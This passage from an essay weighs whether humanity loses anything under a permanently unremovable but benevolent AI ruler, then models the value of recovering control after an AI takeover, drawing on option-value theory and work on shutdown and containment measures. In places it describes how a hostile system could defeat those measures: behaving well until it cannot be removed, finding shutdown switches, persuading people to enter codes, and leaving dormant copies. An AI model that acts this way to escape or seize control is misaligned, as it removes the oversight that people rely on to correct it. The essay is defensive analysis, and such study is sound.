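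Pettit replies that slaves become more secure if their master becomes a better person or less of a master, but only the second makes them freer. This reply is harder to defend when the ruler is an AI system. Human masters are never completely reliable, but a system with error-corrected goals might have less than a one-in-a-billion chance per year of turning on its subjects, while citizens of a republic might face a 1% chance per year of a coup. Republicans have to say that the citizens are freer than the system's subjects, even though the citizens are much more likely to end up under a tyrant.

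That isn't absurd, because they can add that republican freedom is only one good among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community whose members control the rules that govern them, but the rules cover every detail of life. Nobody there dominates anyone else, but hardly anyone would want to join. Philosophers haven't settled how much weight republican freedom deserves.

Another objection is that humans have always lived under forces they can't dismiss, such as gravity, the weather and old age. Republicans can answer that domination requires somebody with a will, and these forces have none. But if humans gradually lost power to many competing AI systems, market pressure rather than any system's will might determine how people lived. People could then be permanently powerless without anyone dominating them. Someone who thinks that would be just as bad as domination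 must object to the loss of control itself, not only to domination.

Individuals might also doubt that the switch benefits them much. In the first world, a woman who wants to dismiss the system needs billions of others to agree. If they never do, she can no more remove it than her counterpart in the second world can. Republicans can say that she has an equal share in controlling the system, which is all that citizens of a democracy have, but this may not comfort a permanent minority much.

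Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere with anyone, and humans could never overthrow him. So if domination is a good enough reason not to want a friendly superintelligent system to exist, it is also a reason not to want God to exist. Many people who want God to exist will therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, though a committed republican could accept the conclusion.

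Luck suggests that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping them when that is right. He imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilization. A friendly system that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can act against them prevents it. The second future is clearly better, even though the system in it dominates people. He also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that raising children without any power to dominate them would deprive the children of more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy.

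These cases show that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harms, but domination could still be bad in itself. Children's rights made family life better by limiting what parents could do, and nobody thinks parents should have more unchecked power than raising children requires. In the original comparison, the switch has no downside, since nobody misuses it and no aliens need protection. Luck could accept that the second world is slightly worse and still think that a good enough system should rule.

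### What the disagreement would change

People who count only welfare have to accept that someone loses nothing when she learns that humanity can never dismiss its ruler, if she also knows that the ruler will always be kind. They can explain why this feels wrong by pointing out that every unremovable ruler in history has been dangerous, and that our feelings probably don't adjust to a guarantee no real ruler could give. This is a good explanation, but it is less convincing because many people still object after they understand the guarantee.

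Republicans have to accept that one world can be worse than another even though nobody in it has lower welfare at any time. They may also have to recommend a future in which people live less well. Suppose they deduct 10 points from any future whose ruler humans can't dismiss, and a future with a dismissible ruler is worth 40. They would reject a future with an undismissible ruler and 45 points of welfare, because 45 − 10 = 35, but accept one with 55. Someone who counts only welfare would choose the undismissible ruler in both cases, so the two sides disagree only if that ruler's advantage in welfare is smaller than the deduction.

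The two sides would agree in most realistic cases, because nobody can guarantee in advance that a ruler will stay kind. People who care only about welfare would want the switch so they could use it if the ruler stopped being kind. Both sides would also usually prefer a comfortable future without a switch to extinction. The deduction for lacking a switch would have to exceed 40 points to make a future worth 40 rank below extinction. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he regards the prospect as a threat.

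The deduction can enter the calculation of expected loss in two ways. If domination is bad for as long as it lasts, the deduction applies every year and lowers *q*, say from 0.4 to 0.3. Permanence then makes domination worse only by making it last longer. But if surrendering power irrevocably is wrong in itself, as Mill's argument suggests, one could count the deduction as a single loss of 10 points, however long the rule turns out to last.

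When the escape rate is a hundredth of the decay rate, the choice between a yearly and a single cost hardly matters, since either raises the expected loss from 59% to 69%. When the escape rate is ten times the decay rate, the yearly cost raises the loss only from 5.5% to 6.4%, but the single cost raises it to 15.5%. Under the single cost, an irrevocable surrender would therefore be serious even if the system was likely to break down fairly soon.

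None of these arguments is strictly about permanence. Republicans object to a system that nobody can remove, even if it collapses after ten years, and they don't object to one that people could remove but keep until humanity dies out. Someone could care about permanence itself if they think a history that ends in freedom is better than one that ends in subordination. On this view, five thousand years under a system followed by five thousand years of freedom would be better than the same two periods in reverse order. But this view gives no reason to prefer the world with the switch, because people are subordinate when humanity ends in both worlds.

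The largest practical disagreement is over whether to build a friendly superintelligence at all. Sparrow thinks a real risk of creating superintelligence is a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it, even if developers could guarantee the system would be benevolent. Someone who counts only welfare would see that guarantee as an excellent reason to go ahead.

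## What the value of being able to recover depends on

People might value a way to dismiss the ruling system even if they never used it, but most would want it mainly for the better future it could lead to. Its worth for that purpose depends on the chance that humans regain control (*p*), the value of the future if they do (*R*) and if they don't (*D*), and the value lost by keeping the possibility open and using it (*C*). The yearly model used *D* for the decay rate instead.

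If humans can recover, the expected value of their future is *pR* + (1 − *p*)*D* − *C*. If they can't, it is *D*. Being able to recover is worth the difference, which simplifies to

*p* × (*R* − *D*) − *C*.

Extinction is again worth 0, and the future humans would have had without the takeover is worth 100. Suppose the chance of recovery is 20%, the recovered future is worth 80 (*R*), life under the system is worth 30 (*D*) and the cost is 4 (*C*). The possibility of recovery is then worth 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6 points. If life under the system is worth 70 instead, the possibility is worth 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2, so people would be better off without it. It is worth having only if the chance of recovery exceeds *C*/(*R* − *D*), which is 8% in the first case and 40% in the second.

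The formula also covers escapes that regain too little to count as recovery. In those cases *R* is simply low.

### Chance, comfort and cost

The chance *p* builds up from the yearly escape rate, and an early escape usually regains more than a late one. People gain less by leaving if life under the system is good, but the possibility of recovery can also change how the system behaves. A ruler that people might remove has a reason to treat them well. If better treatment raised the value of life under the system from 40 to 43, that 3-point gain would far exceed the half a point or so added by a 1% chance of escaping to a future worth 90. But the same ruler also has a reason to disarm people and watch them closely, which could lower the value of their lives by as much as better treatment raises it.

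Preserving the ability to recover means paying for backup systems and spare capacity, even if they are never needed. Attempting to recover through a shutdown or a revolt would do further harm, which can be enormous. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses measures as extreme as shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Losing digital networks could wreck supply chains, and losing electricity could disable equipment that keeps people alive.

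Failed attempts also do harm. Suppose a revolt has a 10% chance of success, freedom is worth 90 points and life under the system is worth 40. The expected gain, before counting any damage, is 5 points. If any attempt, successful or not, does 6 points of damage, people are better off not trying.

### What free humans would do with control

What humans could do after an escape depends partly on what the system leaves them. They would need resources and people who can run a power grid, grow food and settle disputes without the system's help. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by how quickly services return, whether government continues and whether humanity keeps a wide range of choices.

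The value of being able to recover also depends on how well humans would choose if they regained control. In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that human-led futures could easily miss most of the value they could achieve. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future achieves at least half of that value, and a "eutopia" at least 90%.

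Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people do almost anything they want without harming others. War is over, nature is thriving and animals hardly suffer. Yet a single mistake could still deprive this society of most of its potential value. If more good lives make the world better, a civilization that stays in the Solar System might be worth less than a billionth of one that fills the galaxy. People might own conscious software and give it far worse lives than they could. They might instead give it the vote, be outnumbered, and lose whatever is distinctively valuable about human control. Or they might fill the world with blissful beings that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be very good if only pleasure matters but a great waste if other things do too. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that often no choice is safe on every reasonable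 moral view.

They illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one example, the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one factor is close to zero. With five such factors, the expected value is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, roughly 15 times as much.

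If this model is roughly right, restoring most of what people had before a takeover might not be enough. Even if they regained their institutions, knowledge, health and freedom, but the system had reduced the resources within their reach to a tenth, the value of their future would then be a tenth of what it would have been.

In the model, better decisions after an escape could also matter as much as a better chance of escaping. If the best feasible future is worth 100, the expected future of free humans 6.5 and the future under the system 2, recovery gains 4.5 points. If people used their freedom more wisely and raised the value of their expected future to 20, recovery would gain 18 points, which is as good as quadrupling the chance of escape.

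There are several reasons to treat the low figures cautiously. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good the future would be if nobody tried much harder than today to bring about the best outcomes, and they leave deliberate efforts to a later essay. Some moral views are also "easygoing", meaning they count a wide range of futures as nearly ideal, although Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible views aren't. And life in a low-scoring future need not be bleak, since, as a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, even our world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

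The model may also be too optimistic, because none of its factors can be negative. According to *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, this is a major mistake, since humans could easily produce futures that are worse than nothing. If free humans created vast numbers of suffering digital workers, *R* could be negative.

A takeover would itself be some evidence about *R*. Forethought notes that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be poorly coordinated or badly led, so its future is probably worth less than average. A civilization that lost control of its AI systems may have had the same faults, and it could still have them after escaping. But a population that escaped through an organized revolt would have shown that it can cooperate, while one that escaped only because the system broke down would not.

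### When recovery makes things worse

If life under the system is better than freedom would be, the value of recoverability is negative even when preserving it requires no sacrifice. With *D* at 80, *R* at 60 and a 50% chance of escape, that value is 0.5 × (60 − 80) = −10. This could happen if a benevolent system had ruled for so long that humans could no longer manage without it.

It may seem odd that having an extra possibility could hurt anyone. If people can decide whether to leave and know what each future is worth, they will simply stay, and the possibility is worth nothing rather than −10. It does harm only if they leave by mistake, or if they have no choice because the system fails on its own. So a switch that people can decline to use is safer than an equal chance of a breakdown. (People who value self-government for its own sake would give freedom more than 60, and might rightly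 use the switch.)

The decision can also be risky. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that, on their definitions, a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed. The 60% chance of eutopia is worth at least 54% as much as the best feasible future, and many of the futures that seem wonderful are worth less than half as much as the best one. A revolt against a comfortable ruler might offer such a gamble. But they add that an outcome can be worth hoping for even if it would be wrong to choose it, for example because choosing it would put other people in great danger.

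### Why averages mislead

Nobody knows in advance what kind of system would take over. Using an average value for each term in the formula to account for this can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose a kind ruling system and a harsh one are equally likely. Life under the kind system is worth 80, and humans have a 50% chance of getting free. Life under the harsh system is worth 2, and humans' chance of getting free is 1%. Freedom is worth 90 in both cases, and keeping the possibility of getting free has no downside.

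| | Kind system | Harsh system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of life under the system | 80 | 2 | 41 |
| Gain from getting free | 10 | 88 | 49 |
| Chance of getting free | 50% | 1% | 25.5% |
| Value of being able to recover | 5 | 0.88 | 2.94 |

The possibility of escape is worth 5 points under a kind system and 0.88 under a harsh one, so its expected value is about 2.9 points. Multiplying the average chance by the average gain instead gives 0.255 × 49, or about 12.5 points. This is more than four times too high because escape is most likely where people have the least to gain from it.

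If the main way out were release, recovery would probably be more likely under a kind system, because a system that cares about humans might hand back control and one that doesn't would have no reason to. If the only way out were a hardware failure that was equally likely under both systems, the two chances of recovery would be the same and the value would be 12.5. If people under harsh rule fought their way out half the time and contented people got out only 1% of the time, the value would rise to about 22. That could happen if the harsh system were also incompetent, but a competent one would presumably be hard to overthrow no matter how much people hated it.

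Raising the chance of escape by ten percentage points adds 1 point of value under the kind system and 8.8 under the harsh one. The harsh system might be so much harder to escape that the same effort raises the chance by only two percentage points, but the gain would still be larger, at about 1.8 points. Efforts to preserve the ability to recover should therefore focus on methods that don't depend on the ruler's goodwill.

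A similar problem has come up in a debate about human extinction. Some people argue that even if we don't know whether humanity's future will be good or bad, we should keep civilization going, because our descendants will know more and can always stop later if it turns out badly, whereas nobody can bring humanity back. This argument relies on option value, the extra worth of a choice that people can revise once they know more.

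The objection, set out in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, is that people in the worst futures probably couldn't stop. If they had the power and the motivation to reflect carefully and act together, their world wouldn't be so terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make the same point about deciding whether to settle space. They expect most of the future's suffering to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, which would make that decision worse than we would today. The researcher Lukas Gloor adds that things could go wrong by accident and pass a point of no return before compassionate people gained control.

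The objection is right about recovery that relies on a ruler releasing people, since people usually have less need to escape a ruler that would release them. It is weaker against recovery by other means. The argument about extinction depends on future decision-makers being both powerful and well-meaning. People under a harsh system already want to leave but lack the power to, and others could try to preserve some of that power for them in advance. One commenter complains that the essay's title suggests that the objection applies to keeping options open in general, when it is about preventing extinction.

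Gloor himself thinks that option value has some weight, because later generations will know more and will still have some dangers to reduce even after long reflection. But another commenter warns that keeping humanity's options open isn't the same as keeping your own open. Humans might use their power to take revenge or to punish outsiders, and someone who expects this should put a lower value on *R*.

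### Decisions that can't be taken back

The best time to protect the ability to recover is before anyone hands over power. In 1974, economists worked out the basic theory of irreversible decisions by studying projects that would permanently change the natural environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) did this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry did it independently.

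Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their result with two periods. Planners can develop a piece of land in the first period, or preserve it and decide again in the second. Development is permanent. In the first period, nobody knows what the developed or preserved land will be worth in the second, but everyone will know when the second begins.

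Suppose the land is a valley that could hold a dam. In the first period, the dam would bring 10 more than the valley. In the second, the wild valley will be worth 50, and the dam will be worth either 100 or 20 with equal probability, an expected value of 60. Planners who use only the averages will build now and expect 10 + 60 = 70. Planners who wait can build the dam if it turns out to be worth 100 and otherwise keep the valley, for an expected 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. Waiting is therefore better, even though the dam has a higher expected value than the valley in both periods.

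Planners who ignored the chance to learn would value the second period at 60, since they would plan to build whatever happened. With learning it is worth 75. The difference of 15 is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher originally called "quasi-option value". In general, if *X* and *Y* are the uncertain values of the two alternatives, it is

E[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(E[*X*], E[*Y*]),

where E means the expected value. This is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can always do at least as well as someone who has to choose beforehand. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher shows that business economists use an equivalent formula for the value of postponing an investment, which resembles a financial option to buy a share later at a fixed price.

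The result holds only if planners will know more in the second period than in the first and can use what they learn to change course. Delay isn't automatically the cautious choice. According to the OECD, the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for instance when a fishing company buys boats that have no other use.

Suppose a government is considering handing power to a superintelligent system. Compared with keeping control, the handover would bring a gain of 100 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 100 otherwise. An irrevocable handover has an expected gain of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. If the government could find out beforehand how the handover would go, it would hand over power only in the good case, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 100 = 70. The option value is therefore 70 − 40 = 30, which is the most the government should give up for perfect information or for a perfect way to take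 power back.

Real safeguards are imperfect. Suppose that making the handover revocable reduces its value by 10, and that if the handover goes badly, people notice and completely undo it with probability *s*. Avoiding a loss of 100 in those cases makes revocability worth 0.3 × *s* × 100 = 30*s* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *s* is more than one third.

The minimum *s* is higher if people also revoke some good handovers by mistake. If they revoke a tenth of them, they lose 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7 points, and *s* has to exceed 57%. If they revoke more than about 29% of them, revocability isn't worth 10 points even if they catch every bad handover. The minimum is also higher if people can repair only part of the damage. If taking power back reduces the loss from 100 to 40, it saves 60 points rather than 100, and *s* has to exceed 56% even if people never revoke a good handover.

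*s* is the chance that the procedure for taking power back works when the system is hostile, because that is when people need it. It is easy to measure a different probability by mistake. Suppose the procedure works 95% of the time with a well-behaved system, 10% of the time with a hostile one, and about 70% of the time averaged over all handovers. The average is well above one third, but *s* is only 10%, so people would be giving up 10 points for something worth 3. Tests on cooperative systems could give very good results and still provide almost no evidence about *s*.

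Waiting may also teach people less than it does in the example of the valley. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some of the best evidence about how a superintelligent system would use power might come only from giving it some. That would favor a limited trial over a long wait, but a trial works only if a bad system behaves badly while people can still remove it. If four out of five bad systems behaved well until people could no longer take power back, the trial would catch only 20% of them, which is below the one third needed.

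### Comparing joint risks

Sienicki and Sienicki advise considering the chance of losing control together with the chance of recovering. On that basis, a society that is good at recovering may be safer than one that rarely loses control. Suppose society A has a 10% chance of losing control and would recover from 90% of such losses. Its chance of a permanent loss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Society B has a 3% chance of losing control but would recover from 20% of such losses, so its chance of a permanent loss is 0.03 × 0.8 = 2.4%.

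Temporary losses also do harm. Suppose a permanent loss does 95 points of harm and a temporary one does 10. Society A's expected harm is 0.01 × 95 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.85 points, compared with 0.024 × 95 + 0.006 × 10 = 2.34 for society B, so society A still does better. But recovery may itself be very destructive, for example if it means shutting down the world's electricity. If a temporary loss does more than about 16 points of harm, society B does better, because preventing losses then matters more than being able to recover from them.

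Sienicki and Sienicki also insist on a separate term for permanent losses that don't involve a catastrophe. Society A might recover well from sudden disasters because it relies on AI systems to manage emergencies. If that reliance brings a 2% chance of losing control gradually and permanently, society A's total risk of a permanent loss is 3%, which is higher than society B's, provided society B has no such risk.

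To recover from a catastrophe, people also have to survive, rebuild enough of civilization and regain their influence over it. If each has a 90% chance of success, the chance of achieving all three could be anywhere from 70%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply multiplying the three chances, which gives 73%, because the failures may share causes.

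### Preserving the capacity to recover

Gruetzemacher starts from the distinction between loss of control that is "extremely costly" to reverse and loss that is "impossible" to reverse. He thinks preparation can move some scenarios from the second group to the first. He argues that if humans based safeguards on physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligent system can't get around, they wouldn't have to outsmart it. For example, hardware in autonomous machines could require a cryptographic code before they act, and people could keep a physical means of rapidly shutting down power plants.

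He identifies data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity as the infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate around the world. Containing a system means cutting off its access to these. People would then have to remove the threat before turning everything back on, because the system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

The right response also depends on whether an AI system is resisting it. If many AI systems interact in a harmful way that nobody intended, automatic circuit breakers could stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could introduce these now with fairly little political difficulty. Against a system that adapts and resists, he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, some of which would need national security authorization.

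Stix and colleagues focus on what access people give AI systems in the first place. They recommend deciding which uses are high-stakes, asking what each tool would allow a system to do, and granting only the permissions a task requires. They also want governments to have emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They think these precautions would have to continue even if researchers learned how to give AI systems the right goals, because such a system could still malfunction.

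Gradual loss of control calls for other measures. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend retaining human expertise, keeping infrastructure that doesn't depend on AI, and making sure people can challenge decisions and switch to workable alternatives. They warn that a backup is of little use if it relies on the infrastructure it is supposed to replace. Forethought lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep humanity's options open. For example, a handover could expire by default, so people wouldn't have to agree to end it.

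Most of these measures would raise the chance of recovery mainly in the early stages. A superintelligent system that had ruled for decades would have had time to find every shutdown switch and replace every machine that needed a human's code. A system might also persuade someone to enter a code it couldn't break. Gruetzemacher builds on security research that aims to leave a superintelligent system with only those attacks that have a significant chance of failing or being detected, including human persuasion. Achieving this would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the measures worked.

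Food reserves, medical supplies and spare electrical capacity would help people after an escape however it came about. They would reduce the harm from a shutdown and leave people more to rebuild with. But nobody knows how well any of this would work on a global scale. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that drills and local incidents can test particular methods, but applying the results to a worldwide disaster requires many further assumptions.

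Such preparation takes time, and people who die while a cure is delayed can't benefit from it later. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that delay can do harm, and say that requirements for authorizing dangerous actions have to take this into account. Competition can make delay much more harmful. In the handover example, suppose another year of work would raise the chance of detecting and undoing a bad handover from 20% to 50%. This would raise the expected gain from 36 to 45 points, after subtracting 10 points for the extra year. But if there is a 25% chance that a careless rival hands over power first, with an expected loss of 20, waiting is worth only 0.75 × 45 − 0.25 × 20, or about 29 points, which is less than the original 36. The extra year would therefore be worthwhile only if rivals agreed to wait too. Stockpiling food and medicine, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to slow down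 AI development.

People who believe they can recover from a loss of control may also become complacent and take more risks with AI. Suppose they have a 5% chance of losing control and would recover from 20% of such losses, so the risk of a permanent loss is 4%. Better preparation raises the recovery rate to 50%. If they then become less careful and the chance of losing control rises to 10%, the risk of a permanent loss rises to 5%. The preparation lowers that risk only if the chance of losing control stays below 8%.

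Greater confidence in recovery could also reduce the danger. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they knew that people could get through it, and that an AI system considering a takeover might be deterred if it was less sure of success. Nobody has measured either effect, or how much complacency preparing for recovery would cause. Governments could limit that complacency by setting the rules for developing and deploying AI as if recovery were impossible, while still preparing to recover.
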